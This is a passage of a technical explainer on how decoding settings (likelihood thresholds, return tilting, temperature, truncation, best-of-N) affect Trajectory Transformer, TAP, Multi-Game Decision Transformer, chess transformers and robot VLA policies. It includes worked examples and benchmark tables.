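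None of these results compares two decoders on the same weights. The locomotion, expert and AntMaze figures come from networks trained on different datasets, and the goal-reaching networks also had a different input. The paper does show that one design can support all three kinds of behaviour. Anyone could run the missing comparison on one network without training anything, because the repository offers trained weights for 16 datasets and contains both a likelihood search and a reward search.

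### Changing the score on one model

Jiang and colleagues came close to making that comparison with the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP), a successor to the Trajectory Transformer. TAP compresses three time steps of a trajectory into one of 512 codes. One network predicts which codes are likely in the current state, and another turns a sequence of codes back into states, actions and rewards. A 15-step plan for Hopper takes five codes, compared with 240 tokens in the Trajectory Transformer. TAP chooses an action in under 0.05 seconds.

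TAP's score combines return with likelihood:

$$g = \text{predicted return} + \alpha \ln \min\!\big(p(z),\, \beta^{M}\big).$$

Here p(z) is the probability of the plan's codes, M is the number of codes, and β sets a threshold of $\beta^M$. Above the threshold, the second term is the same for every plan, so only the predicted return matters. Below it, a plan's score falls as the plan becomes less likely. Jiang and colleagues set α higher than the largest possible return, so a plan 2.7 times less likely than the threshold is penalized by more than any return could add.

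The threshold isn't used in training, so changing it changes only the decoder. With β = 0.00001, hardly any plan falls below the threshold, and the agent chooses plans by predicted return alone. With β = 0.5, nearly every plan falls below it, so the agent imitates by taking the most probable plan. The results below are D4RL scores, first averaged over 12 locomotion datasets and then for the dataset where changing the threshold affected the score most.

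| β | Average | Hopper, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (almost pure return) | 57.6 | 19.9 |
| 0.002 | 80.5 | 94.4 |
| 0.01 | 81.0 | 93.2 |
| 0.05 (default) | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 97.0 |
| 0.5 (almost pure imitation) | 65.8 | 3.0 |

Here, changing a single planning setting in either direction can take Hopper from near-expert performance to almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure at the return-seeking end to prediction error, with the search selecting unusual plans whose returns the model overestimates. The failure at the imitation end probably has to do with the data. The medium-replay recordings come from a policy at many stages of its training, including early ones, so the most typical behaviour in them isn't necessarily good.

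The sensitivity varies a good deal between datasets. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, the scores stay between 36.2 and 42.2 over the entire range of β. The average is also nearly flat from 0.002 to 0.1, so a designer doesn't have to find an exact value, only to avoid the extremes. (With 512 codes, a code chosen at random has a probability of about 0.002, so even the loosest of the settings that worked asks for plans at least as likely as random ones.)

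The planning horizon had a smaller effect on average. Scores rose from 71.9 with 3-step plans to 81.6 with 9 steps and 82.5 with 15, then were 82.4 with 21. On Hopper's medium-replay data, however, extending the plan from 3 steps to 9 raised the score from 29.4 to 90.2. Jiang and colleagues note that Hopper falls easily and that a fall ends the run, so two similar actions can soon have very different consequences. On one Walker2d dataset, extending the plan from 15 steps to 21 lowered the score from 64.9 to 52.0.

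### Where the candidates come from

A search can select only from the candidates it generates. Janner and colleagues argue that this protects the Trajectory Transformer, because its candidate actions come from the same network as its predictions. The candidates therefore resemble actions in the training data, where the predictions are most reliable. A planner free to try any action would tend to find those that the model wrongly predicts will do well. The researchers compare this to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a classifier.

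Jiang and colleagues tested how much the source of the candidates matters. When they replaced TAP's beam search with best-of-N selection among 2,048 complete plans, the average score fell from 82.5 to 78.3. When they instead drew the codes uniformly, ignoring the model's probabilities, performance fell by 37.9%, even though the penalty on unlikely plans was still in place. So performance depended much more on the base distribution than on the search algorithm.

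A more thorough search may not help if the value estimates used to rank plans are poor. On AntMaze-Ultra, an extra-large maze that Jiang and colleagues built, the recorded data were too sparse to learn good estimates. TAP scored 22 and 26 on two datasets with plain sampling, and 21 and 22 with beam search. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so beam search was not clearly worse, but it brought no visible benefit.

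A later planner, described in *Offline Trajectory Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), generates candidates differently, by adding a small random change to each action in a recorded trajectory. One transformer predicts the next state, another predicts the reward, and a beam search keeps the sequences with the highest total reward. The size of the random change limits how far a plan can depart from the data, as the action cutoff does in the Trajectory Transformer. But the score has no return-to-go term, so rewards beyond the end of the segment don't count.

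*Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) orders its tokens from coarse to fine instead of from early to late. The first tokens give the rough shape of the whole trajectory, and later ones add detail. The planner picks tokens greedily, one at a time, to suit an objective the user chooses at run time, so the same model can serve different purposes, as in the Trajectory Transformer. It can then adjust the result by continuous optimisation. Running that optimisation without the token search gave substantially worse results, which fits Janner and colleagues' argument about unrestricted planners.

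A mathematical argument also supports planning with compressed codes. If each step of a randomly chosen plan has a 90% chance of being feasible, independently of the others, a 15-step plan is feasible about 21% of the time and a 100-step plan about 0.003% of the time. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) proves that searching over learned codes avoids this exponential decline if the codes already capture which trajectories are feasible. TAP's result with uniformly drawn codes suggests that, in practice, it also matters which codes the search tries.

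### A gamble that looks like a sure thing

The Trajectory Transformer's search can also go wrong even when every prediction of the network is correct, because it compares actions as if the most likely next observation were certain to happen (see the last row of the settings table).

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 3 points and a gamble that wins 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. The outcome of the gamble appears in the next state, and the points arrive one step later. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, so the agent should take the safe option.

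The released code begins well, scoring each action by the mean predicted return before it fills in the next state. (The figures ignore discounting, which makes little difference here.) The network then fills in the most likely next state, in which the gamble has been won, and from there correctly predicts a reward of 10.

| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 3 | −2 |
| Score after one step of planning | 3 | −2 |
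| Score after two steps | 3 | 10 |

A planner that looks one step ahead takes the safe option, but one that looks two steps ahead can take the gamble. The longer plan is worse because it is based on a single outcome instead of an average over outcomes. If the points arrived in the same step as the action, the code would average over them and avoid the problem.

The gamble reaches the second step only if some of the candidates that contain it stay in the beam. Suppose the action cutoff leaves both options available and the model samples the gamble 30% of the time. About 179 of the 256 candidates are then safe, and they fill all 128 places, so the search drops the gamble while its score is still −2. If the model samples the gamble 70% of the time, only about 77 candidates are safe. Gambles take the other 51 places, and one step later they have the highest scores. Whether the same decoder makes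 the mistake therefore depends on how often the recorded players gambled.

Sampling the next state instead of taking the most likely one would make the problem worse. Suppose the gamble won only 10% of the time. With 51 gambling candidates, each with its own sampled outcome, the chance that at least one wins is 99.5%. The search would then rank a winning candidate first, in effect doing best-of-N selection on lucky outcomes.

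Greedy decoding of observations can also be too pessimistic. If a gamble had a 40% chance of winning 100 points and a 60% chance of losing 1, the plan's predicted return would be −1, although the gamble is worth 39.4 points on average.

Another setting in the code changes the agent's attitude to risk by scoring a plan by a chosen percentile of the predicted return instead of the mean. In the original gamble, the 50th percentile is a gain of 10 and the 30th is a loss of 20. For a planner that looks one step ahead, raising the percentile setting from 0.3 to 0.5 would make the agent accept the gamble instead of refusing it, with no change to the network.

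This tendency to plan on good luck is called optimism bias. It is a particular problem in driving, where the result of a manoeuvre depends on what other drivers do. The Decision Transformer is also prone to it, although it doesn't search. In the example, every recorded run that earned 10 points includes the gamble, so the model gambles when given a target return of 10.

The D4RL results above provide little evidence about optimism bias because the simulated physics is deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a planner cannot count on lucky outcomes. An agent could score well on all of these tasks and still misjudge risky actions in environments where outcomes depend on chance.

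A penalty on unlikely plans does not remove the problem either. If the recorded players gambled half the time, the sequence "gamble and win" has a probability of 30%. That is well above a threshold of 5%, so TAP's score would not penalise it, and winning is more likely than losing anyway. The penalty guards against plans for which the model's predictions are unreliable, but here the model's odds are exactly right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that one of TAP's codes can stand for a choice by the agent, a random event in the environment or a mixture of both, and they say it is unclear whether TAP can handle random environments without modification.

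*Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* penalises uncertainty in another way. Its model predicts a mean and a variance for every point on a trajectory, and the planner lowers the score of plans with high variance to discard poor ones. In principle this could filter out some gambles, since a plan that might end in two very different places should have a high variance. But it would fail if the tokens specified the outcome along with the action, because the variance given "gamble and win" is low.

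A more direct remedy is to learn separate models of the agent's decisions and the environment's responses. The planner can then choose among decisions while treating the responses as outside its control. If it averages over the responses, it values the gamble at −2, and if it plans for the worst response, it values the gamble at −20. Either way, it takes the safe option. But a planner that assumes the worst would turn down the gamble even if it won 99% of the time and was worth 9.7 points on average.

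## Expert action inference in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which Lee and colleagues trained on 41 Atari games, uses a short procedure called expert action inference to choose a target return at each step. The number κ (kappa) controls how strongly the procedure favours high returns. The model does this without the search used by the Trajectory Transformer, which finds high-reward behaviour by generating many possible futures and ranking them.

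### Recordings from beginner to expert

The recordings show a deep Q-network (DQN), an older type of Atari agent, learning each game from scratch. For each game, Lee and colleagues took two training runs, 50 snapshots of the agent from each run, and a million steps of play from each snapshot. They kept both good and bad play, for a total of 4.1 billion steps across all games. A network that imitated these recordings faithfully would often play like a beginner, because the DQN was a beginner for part of each run.

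The return tokens let the network distinguish levels of skill. Every reward in the recordings is clipped to between −1 and 1, so a return is closer to a count of scoring events than to the on-screen score. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100.

A user who had to set targets by hand would need to know what a good return is in all 41 games. Expert action inference takes the target from the network's own predictions instead:

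1. The network receives the last four frames and outputs a log-probability for every return from −20 to 100.
2. The program adds κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low) to the log-probability of each return R, where R_low is −20, R_high is 100 and κ is 10.
3. The program converts the results back into probabilities and samples one return.
4. The network receives that return as part of its input and outputs probabilities for the 18 possible actions.
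5. The program samples an action and executes it, and the procedure starts again on the next frame.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to sampling from

$$P_\kappa(R) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R+20}{120}\right),$$

which is a value tilt on the return. Lee and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule, borrowing an idea from language modelling, where a classifier can steer generated text. Their classifier would judge whether play is expert-level, but they never train one. They simply assume that the probability of "expert" grows exponentially with the return, at a rate set by κ. With κ at 10, each extra point of return multiplies a return's odds by about 1.09. Thirty extra points multiply them by 12, and the full range from −20 to 100 by 22,000.

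In this procedure, κ controls how well the agent plays, as the user's target return does in the original Decision Transformer. At κ = 0, the program samples returns as the network predicts them, and the agent imitates the whole mixture of recordings. Raising κ produces better play from the same weights, and a negative κ would produce worse play. Google Research's *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* describes a system that can play at a desired level of competency.

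The program samples a new target return on every frame instead of subtracting rewards from an initial target, so it may follow a target of 50 with one of 20. The network's input also contains returns for the three previous frames. The program can keep the returns it originally sampled for those frames or regenerate them on every new frame. Lee and colleagues found that regenerating them worked well, although the input can then contain targets that never guided an action.

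### Whether to fire

Suppose that in some situation the network assigns probability 0.9 to a return of 20 and 0.1 to a return of 50. The agent fires with probability 0.2 if the target is 20 and 0.8 if it is 50. At κ = 0, the chance of firing is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%.

At κ = 10, the 30-point gap multiplies the odds of the higher return by e^2.5, or 12.2. This raises the probability of a target of 50 from 10% to 58%, and the chance of firing to 55%. At κ = 20, the chance of firing is 77%. It can't exceed 80% at any κ, because the program still samples the action from the network's unaltered probabilities for a target of 50.

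Lee and colleagues also truncate. They sample both returns and actions at temperature 1 from what they call the "top 85th percentile" of the network's scores, a rule they say nucleus sampling inspired. If that means top-p with p = 0.85, the effect on the return depends on whether truncation comes before or after the tilt:

| κ | Target of 50 (no truncation) | Fires (no truncation) | Fires (truncation before tilt) | Fires (truncation after tilt) |
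|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 58% | 55% | 20% | 55% |
| 20 | 94% | 77% | 20% | 80% |

Before the tilt, the return of 20 alone has 90% of the probability, which is enough to satisfy the rule. Truncation therefore deletes the return of 50, and no value of κ can bring it back. After a tilt at κ = 10, neither return reaches 85% by itself, so both survive and truncation changes nothing. After a tilt at κ = 20, the return of 50 has 94%, and truncation deletes the return of 20 instead. (Truncating the actions has no effect in this example, since the likelier of the two actions never has more than 80%.)

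Truncating before the tilt can help, because a strong tilt magnifies small errors. For example, if the best return anyone ever gets in a game is 10, a network might still wrongly give a return of 100 a probability of 0.1%. A tilt at κ = 10 multiplies the odds of that return by about 1,800, so the program would choose the impossible target 64% of the time. Truncating first would prevent this, but it would also remove real but rare returns, like the 50 in the firing example.

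The published pseudocode includes the tilt but omits truncation, so the order of the two steps has to be determined from the released code. The same is true of the meaning of "percentile", which could refer to rank instead of cumulative probability. If the program keeps only scores above the 85th percentile by rank, it keeps about 18 of the 121 returns and 3 of the 18 actions. It would then keep both returns in the firing example, whichever step came first.

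### A high return may only be good luck

The procedure tilts returns, but the effect on actions has a simple form too. Summing over all the returns that the program might sample gives

$$\pi_\kappa(a) \;\propto\; P(a)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\kappa R/120}\,\middle|\,a\right],$$

where P(a) is the probability of action a at κ = 0. Each action's weight is the average of an exponential, and a few very high returns can dominate such an average. The tilt therefore favours actions with uncertain results, even when their average result is worse.

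Suppose the recorded players defended half the time, which always led to a return of 20, and attacked the other half, which led to 50 in one case out of five and 0 in the rest, for an average of 10. At κ = 0, an agent with perfectly accurate predictions attacks 50% of the time and averages a return of 15. At κ = 10 it attacks 72% of the time and averages 12.8, and at κ = 20 it attacks 97% of the time and averages 10.3. Tilting by an action's true advantage can't push performance below that of the base policy, but this procedure tilts by individual returns, which include luck.

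This is the optimism bias that also affects the Trajectory Transformer's search. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) trace it to such models struggling to separate the policy's effect on the return from the environment's. They note that the Atari benchmarks, like D4RL, are mostly deterministic. Lee and colleagues reduced randomness further by switching off sticky actions, a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random, so their scores provide little evidence about optimism bias either.

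### What 126% measures

Lee and colleagues measure play with the human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human player. They summarise the scores across games with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. The main network, with 200 million parameters, reached 126%, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. Agents trained on a single game still did better than any multi-game agent.

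The agent also beat the best recorded score in several games. Lee and colleagues used the agent's three best episodes rather than its average because they were comparing it with the DQN's best play. The result shows how well the agent can play on a good run, but is weaker evidence of how it usually plays.

Each game's score is an average over 16 episodes. The main network was trained only once because this took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Lee and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter version five times from different random starting points, and its interquartile mean averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the large network varies by a similar amount, a 25-point lead over the data is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

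The Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored higher than a behaviour cloning agent in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues present this as a test of whether expert action inference improves on cloning, but the two agents differ in their weights as well as in how they choose actions. The team trained the cloning network separately, on sequences with the return tokens removed, so it never learned to predict returns or to act on them.

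Training could therefore explain some of the gap. Lee and colleagues argue that predicting returns and rewards encourages a network to learn better representations of its environment, and the cloning network predicted rewards but not returns. Truncation can't explain the gap by favouring one agent, since both sampled actions at temperature 1 with the same cutoff. Lee and colleagues chose that cutoff because it gave the highest performance for both.

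A fair test of the decoder would run the Decision Transformer's own weights at κ = 0 and κ = 10. Lee and colleagues set κ to 10 in all their experiments, so they did not make this comparison or measure how performance changes as κ rises. The comparison would need no training, since they released the network.

Another experiment, using the 40-million-parameter models, compares selecting good play at run time with selecting it before training. For the latter, the training data was limited to the best 10% of episodes in each game. Behavioural cloning improved when trained on this expert data. But a Decision Transformer trained on all the data, including beginner play, scored higher than both the cloning agent and the Decision Transformer trained only on expert data. This suggests that recordings of bad play are useful as long as something at run time steers the agent away from imitating them,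 though each agent was again trained separately.

### The highest of 128 returns

Lee and colleagues also tried a decoder without κ. It samples 128 returns from the network's predictions and conditions the action on the highest, which is best-of-N selection applied to targets. They sampled returns at an inverse temperature of 0.75 (T = 1.33) with no cutoff, and used a stricter cutoff than before for actions, the "top 50th percentile". With these settings, they found that it worked about as well as the decoder with κ.

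The two decoders can make different choices even when their average scores are similar, because best-of-N selection ignores how much higher one return is than another. The figures below show how often each decoder would choose a return with a 1% probability under the network when the only other possible return is 20.

| The rare return | Tilt, κ = 10 | Highest of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.1% | 98% |
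| 100 | 89% | 98% |

When the rare return is only one point higher than the common one, the tilt nearly always keeps the common return, while the highest-of-128 rule nearly always picks the rare one. If the action that goes with a return of 21 is unusual, the highest-of-128 rule will make the agent behave unusually for almost no benefit. The rule is also more vulnerable to errors in the network's predictions, because a falsely high return only has to appear once in 128 draws to be picked.

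In the firing example, how the action cutoff is interpreted affects the agent's behaviour as much as some changes in κ do. A return of 50 is almost certain to appear among 128 samples, so the target is nearly always 50 and firing has a probability of 80%. If the cutoff means top-p with p = 0.5, only firing is kept, and the agent fires every time. If it means keeping the more likely half of the 18 actions, the agent fires 80% of the time.

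### New targets for the same weights

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) provided much better evidence about decoding in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*. They took the released 200-million-parameter network and changed only how the program chooses returns. This raised the interquartile mean from 135% to 173% of human level, a relative improvement of 28%, without any further training. They tested on 39 of the 41 games and ran 50 episodes per game.

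Tatematsu and Wachi criticise the original rule because its tilt uses the range from −20 to 100 in every game, although the returns that players can reach differ greatly between games. With κ set to 10, the tilt favours the best return over the worst by a factor of only 2.3 in a game where returns run from 0 to 10, but by a factor of about 4,200 where they run from 0 to 100. They also show two games in which the original rule could select targets between 60 and 100 at the start of an episode, although no recorded episode had such a return. The network then has to choose an action for a target that did not appear in training.

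Their replacement, the Multi-Game Target Return Optimizer, has two parts. The first replaces the assumed exponential with a proportion measured from the data. For each return in each game, it calculates how many of the recorded episodes with that return came from the final 10% of the DQN's training, which they label as expert, as a share of all recorded episodes with that return. If 60% of the 50-point episodes and 5% of the 20-point episodes were expert, 50 points would get 12 times the weight of 20 points, almost the same ratio as with κ = 10. But if expert episodes in a game usually end at 20 points, the rule will favour 20.

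The second part corrects the network's predicted returns. Over the first 20 steps of an episode, the program averages the network's predictions and measures their KL divergence D from the distribution of returns in the recordings. From then on, it uses

$$\frac{1}{1+D}\log P(R) + \left(1-\frac{1}{1+D}\right)\log P_{\text{data}}(R)$$

in place of the network's log-probability, where P_data is the distribution in the recordings. If the two distributions agree, D is zero and the network's prediction stands. If they differ by 1 nat, each gets half the weight.

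Tatematsu and Wachi tested the parts separately and together. Scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

| | Original rule | Expert counts only | Corrected predictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 3.94 | 15.55 | −0.27 | 14.77 |
| Breakout | 8.49 | 10.59 | 8.39 | 11.31 |
| Frostbite | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Kangaroo | 3.93 | 3.81 | 1.70 | 3.76 |
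| Krull | 1.02 | 0.99 | 6.38 | 6.35 |
| Interquartile mean, 39 games | 1.35 | 1.61 | 1.37 | 1.73 |

Most of the average gain comes from the expert counts. Correcting the predictions alone adds almost nothing on average, but it has large effects in both directions on individual games. It makes the agent six times as good in Krull, but drops it from almost four times human level to worse than random in Atlantis. With the expert counts and the correction together, scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in 4. The agent's score in Frostbite fell by more than half, which is far too large a drop to be chance with 50 episodes in each condition.

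Every column uses the same weights, so these differences come from the decoder, unlike the gap between the Decision Transformer and cloning. They don't show that an exponential tilt is a bad idea, because the new rule also has more information, from recordings of the particular game the agent is playing. Tatematsu and Wachi didn't test whether a different κ for each game would do as well. They acknowledge that some tasks may have no expert recordings to count.

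Another problem is that the counts describe whole-episode returns, but the program applies them at every step to the remaining return, which usually shrinks as an episode goes on. Near the end of a game, the rule can still favour a target suited to the beginning.

Other successors choose more than the target return at run time. In the *Elastic Decision Transformer*, the decoder also chooses how much history the network receives. It estimates the best achievable return for several history lengths and selects the length with the highest estimate. It then uses Bayes' rule to find an expert-level return and predicts an action.

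These methods have little effect if the network's actions barely depend on the return. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, 2025) reports this problem in the original Decision Transformer, whose attention mechanism (the part that weighs different inputs) gives little weight to the return tokens. In the firing example, suppose the chance of firing were 25% for a target of 20 and 30% for a target of 50. Raising κ from 0 to 20 would still change the target from nearly always 20 to nearly always 50, but it would raise the chance of firing only from 25.5% to 29.7%.

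## Experiments that vary temperature and truncation

Temperature and truncation are easy to test because changing them takes a line of code and no training. Researchers have varied them in chess networks and robot policies, and the results seem to conflict. Lowering the temperature made one chess network about 360 rating points stronger, but a similar change altered the performance of a widely used robot policy by about one percentage point.

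### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (50 million parameters) on the text of human chess games from Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text contained moves and results, but not the board or the rules. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. They tried temperatures from 0.001, which is greedy play in practice, to 1.5.

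At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly 1500. The model limited to 1000 was more than 400 points stronger than the best players it had learned from. (A player 100 points stronger than an opponent scores about 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win.) Neither model exceeded its limit at high temperatures, and the model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

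Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that greedy choice acts as a majority vote among the players in the data. Suppose two players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. When they miss it, the first always makes blunder X and the second always makes blunder Y. A model trained on both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. Sampling at T = 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, as often as either player, but greedy choice finds it every time.

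The first half of this holds generally. If $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the players, R is the average reward, and a model perfectly reproduces their average $\bar f$, then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so plain sampling never beats the best player. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made the move in any position, which isn't true of real games.

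The vote at low temperature removes errors only if the players make different ones. If both players in the example make blunder X, the model gives it a probability of 60%, and greedy decoding plays it every time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity in its training data. They measured how varied the recorded moves were in common positions, and found that variety fell as the limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. That fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because there are only three models and the measure counts variety among good moves as well as among mistakes. The other two models also reached about the same level despite their different limits, so the failure could be explained equally well if such a small network cannot play much above 1500 without seeing the board. A synthetic classification task supports the diversity condition better,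 because the researchers controlled how noisy the five simulated experts were. At low temperature, the model beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot.

Most of the benefit of low temperature in chess came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games played by the 1000-limited model at T = 0.001 and sampled 100 alternatives at T = 1 for each of its moves. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at T = 0.001, compared with 22.6% at T = 1.

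A model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Temperature affects how often that happens, so part of the gain in rating may come from fewer forfeits. The Stockfish comparison suggests that better moves account for at least some of the gain.

### The same networks in two tournaments

*Beyond Search-Imitation* started from a much stronger network, Chessformer, which picks a move in a single pass without searching ahead. The study trained Chessformer further through self-play in eight ways, combining four methods of controlling exploration with two temperature rules. It then ran one tournament in which every version played its most likely move and another in which the versions sampled their moves.

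Under greedy play, the eight versions ranged from 5.8 Elo points below the original network to 16.6 above it. The reported overall spread was about 30 points, and a lead of that size gives an expected score of about 54%. Under sampling, the ratings ranged from 0 for the original network to 671 for the strongest version, which gives the strongest version an expected score of about 98% against the original.

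The two figures come from slightly different contests. In the sampled tournament, some versions used an adaptive temperature and others sampled at T = 1, although the five entries that used T = 1 still spanned 660 points. The tournaments also used different copies of the version trained at a fixed temperature with an entropy bonus, which rewards a network for keeping its moves varied. The copy in the sampled tournament had a stronger bonus. It was 119 points weaker than the original network under greedy play but 357 points stronger under sampling.

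Greedy play hides differences because it depends only on which move has the highest probability. The other version trained with an entropy bonus, which used the adaptive temperature during training, solved 99.95% of mate-in-one puzzles under greedy choice. But it typically gave the winning move a probability of about 40% (a geometric mean), compared with 92% for the original network. A greedy test of the two would therefore miss a difference that would be large under sampling. Greedy play doesn't hide every difference, however. A version trained directly on puzzle solutions got better at puzzles but lost 258 points in greedy games.

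The original network gives the cleanest result for temperature because its weights stayed the same. The adaptive rule sets T to the entropy of the network's predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss. T is therefore close to zero when one outcome is almost certain and reaches its maximum, about 1.1, when all three are equally likely. In one endgame, the network gave a probability of 68.7% to the only move that mates and 26.6% to a check that doesn't. The rule set T to 0.008, so the network played the mate every time. In a balanced opening, the rule set T to 0.89, which changed the move probabilities little. Over whole games, the rule made the network 361 points stronger than sampling at T = 1, with a margin of error of about 29 points.

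### Robot policies that barely react

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model that writes each robot movement as seven tokens, six for movement and rotation and one for the gripper. Each token has 256 possible values. In *SCALE*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with about 6,000 episodes per setting. They tried four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, four top-k settings and two top-p settings. The ten settings averaged between 76.2% and 77.2%, compared with 75.7% for greedy decoding.

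With that many episodes, chance alone could produce a gap of about one point. All ten settings were compared with the same greedy decoding baseline, so a baseline score that was slightly low by chance would be enough to explain why they all scored higher.

Some effects in the same experiments were much larger. Choi and colleagues applied three of the decoders to π0-FAST, which compresses a series of movements into tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and to SpatialVLA, which has 8,194 tokens in total. SIMPLER is a second simulated benchmark, with four pick-and-place tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

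| Decoder | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0-FAST, SIMPLER | SpatialVLA, SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75.7 | 91.2 | 34.4 | 41.7 |
| T = 1 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 77.2 | 86.2 | 40.3 | 41.3 |

For π0-FAST on LIBERO, sampling at T = 1 raises the failure rate from 8.8% to 15.7%, a difference far too large to be chance. On SIMPLER, the same model seems to do better with sampling, but this is much less certain than the LIBERO result because each task has only 24 episodes per run and almost all of the gain comes from one task, putting a spoon on a towel.

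Choi and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary makes sampling riskier, because a higher temperature spreads probability over more irrelevant tokens. This is probably not the full explanation, since SpatialVLA has the largest vocabulary of the three (last column) but is hardly affected by temperature. The effect of a wrong token may matter more than the number of possible wrong tokens. In OpenVLA, a token next to the right one gives nearly the same movement, whereas π0-FAST's tokens encode the shape of a whole series of movements, so one bad token can distort all of them.

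A robot policy that fills in its tokens in a different order was also insensitive to temperature. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts with 56 blank tokens, enough for eight movements, and fills them in over 12 rounds. In each round it keeps the tokens it is most confident about and blanks out the rest. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, it succeeded 96.2% of the time at T = 0, 96.4% at T = 1, and 96.8% when the temperature fell from 1 to 0 over the rounds. With 500 episodes per setting, the highest and lowest rates differ by only three episodes. Some temperatures may work better than others, but this experiment is too small to identify them.

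### Random only when unsure

A fixed temperature applies to every token, whether the model is certain of it or not. Choi and colleagues set the temperature separately for each token:

$$T = T_0\,\sigma(u), \qquad u = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{sure}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{unsure}}).$$

The function σ is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The distribution $q_{\text{sure}}$ puts almost all the probability on the model's top token and leaves a tiny share ε for the others, while $q_{\text{unsure}}$ is uniform.

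Both reference distributions treat all tokens other than the top one alike, so u depends only on the top token's probability, p_max. With 256 tokens and ε = 10^−12, u is about 27.6 − 33.2 × p_max. For OpenVLA, where $T_0$ is 1, this gives a temperature of 0.99 when p_max is 70%, 0.10 when it is 90%, and 0.02 when it is 95%. The rule in effect switches from normal sampling to greedy decoding as p_max rises past about 83%.

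On LIBERO-Long, the hardest of the four groups of tasks, the switch raised OpenVLA's success rate from 52.7% to 58.0%. The switch alternates between greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1, and neither did as well alone (T = 1 reached 54.7%). This suggests that randomness helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and that the two effects cancel when the temperature is fixed. But the researchers chose the rule's constants on these same tasks, so 58.0% is probably slightly too high. The best fixed setting reached 55.4%, which is close enough that chance could explain part of the remaining gap.

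(The complete SCALE method reaches 63.3%, but it also alters the part of the network that processes images, so that figure doesn't measure decoding alone.)

### When something else picks the action

Temperature plays a different role in best-of-N selection, where each sample is only a candidate. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a planner for household robots that uses this method. A language model proposes actions at a high temperature, and a second model scores each from 0 to 100. In one test with a simulated robot arm, the full planner fitted 60.2% of the objects into the compartments of a cupboard, compared with 53.5% when it did not compare candidates.

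At T = 0 all proposals are identical, so the scorer has nothing to choose between. The planner therefore needs a temperature high enough to make its proposals differ.

A small calculation shows that the temperature can also be too high. Suppose the model gives its usual action a probability of 80%, a better action 10%, and 100 useless actions 0.1% each. The planner draws eight candidates, and the scorer always identifies the better action if it is among them.

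| Temperature | One draw is useless | Better action is among eight draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 1 | 10% | 57% |
| 1.25 | 29% | 62% |
| 2 | 72% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 28% |

At T = 1.25, an agent that executed its first draw would do something useless more than a quarter of the time, but this is the best temperature in the table for an agent that compares eight candidates. Useless candidates do no harm as long as the scorer rejects them. At higher temperatures, there are so many of them that the eight are less likely to include the better action.

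Real scorers are less reliable. The planner of Hong and colleagues also retrains both the proposing model and the scorer during the task, using the results of earlier actions. Without that retraining, comparing candidates raised the share of objects fitted only from 44.5% to 45.2%. The benefit of varied proposals thus depended on retraining the scorer. Changing the temperature would also change the models' weights, because they would be retrained on the results of different actions.

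In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) gave a small language model 1,000 chess problems in which one move gives check or checkmate. With greedy decoding and a single attempt, about 60% of its moves were legal and about 12% solved the problem. Fauber then let the program sample up to 100 times until it found a legal move. With this resampling, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 3.5 increased legal moves to over 99% and solutions to 24%, after which both levelled off.

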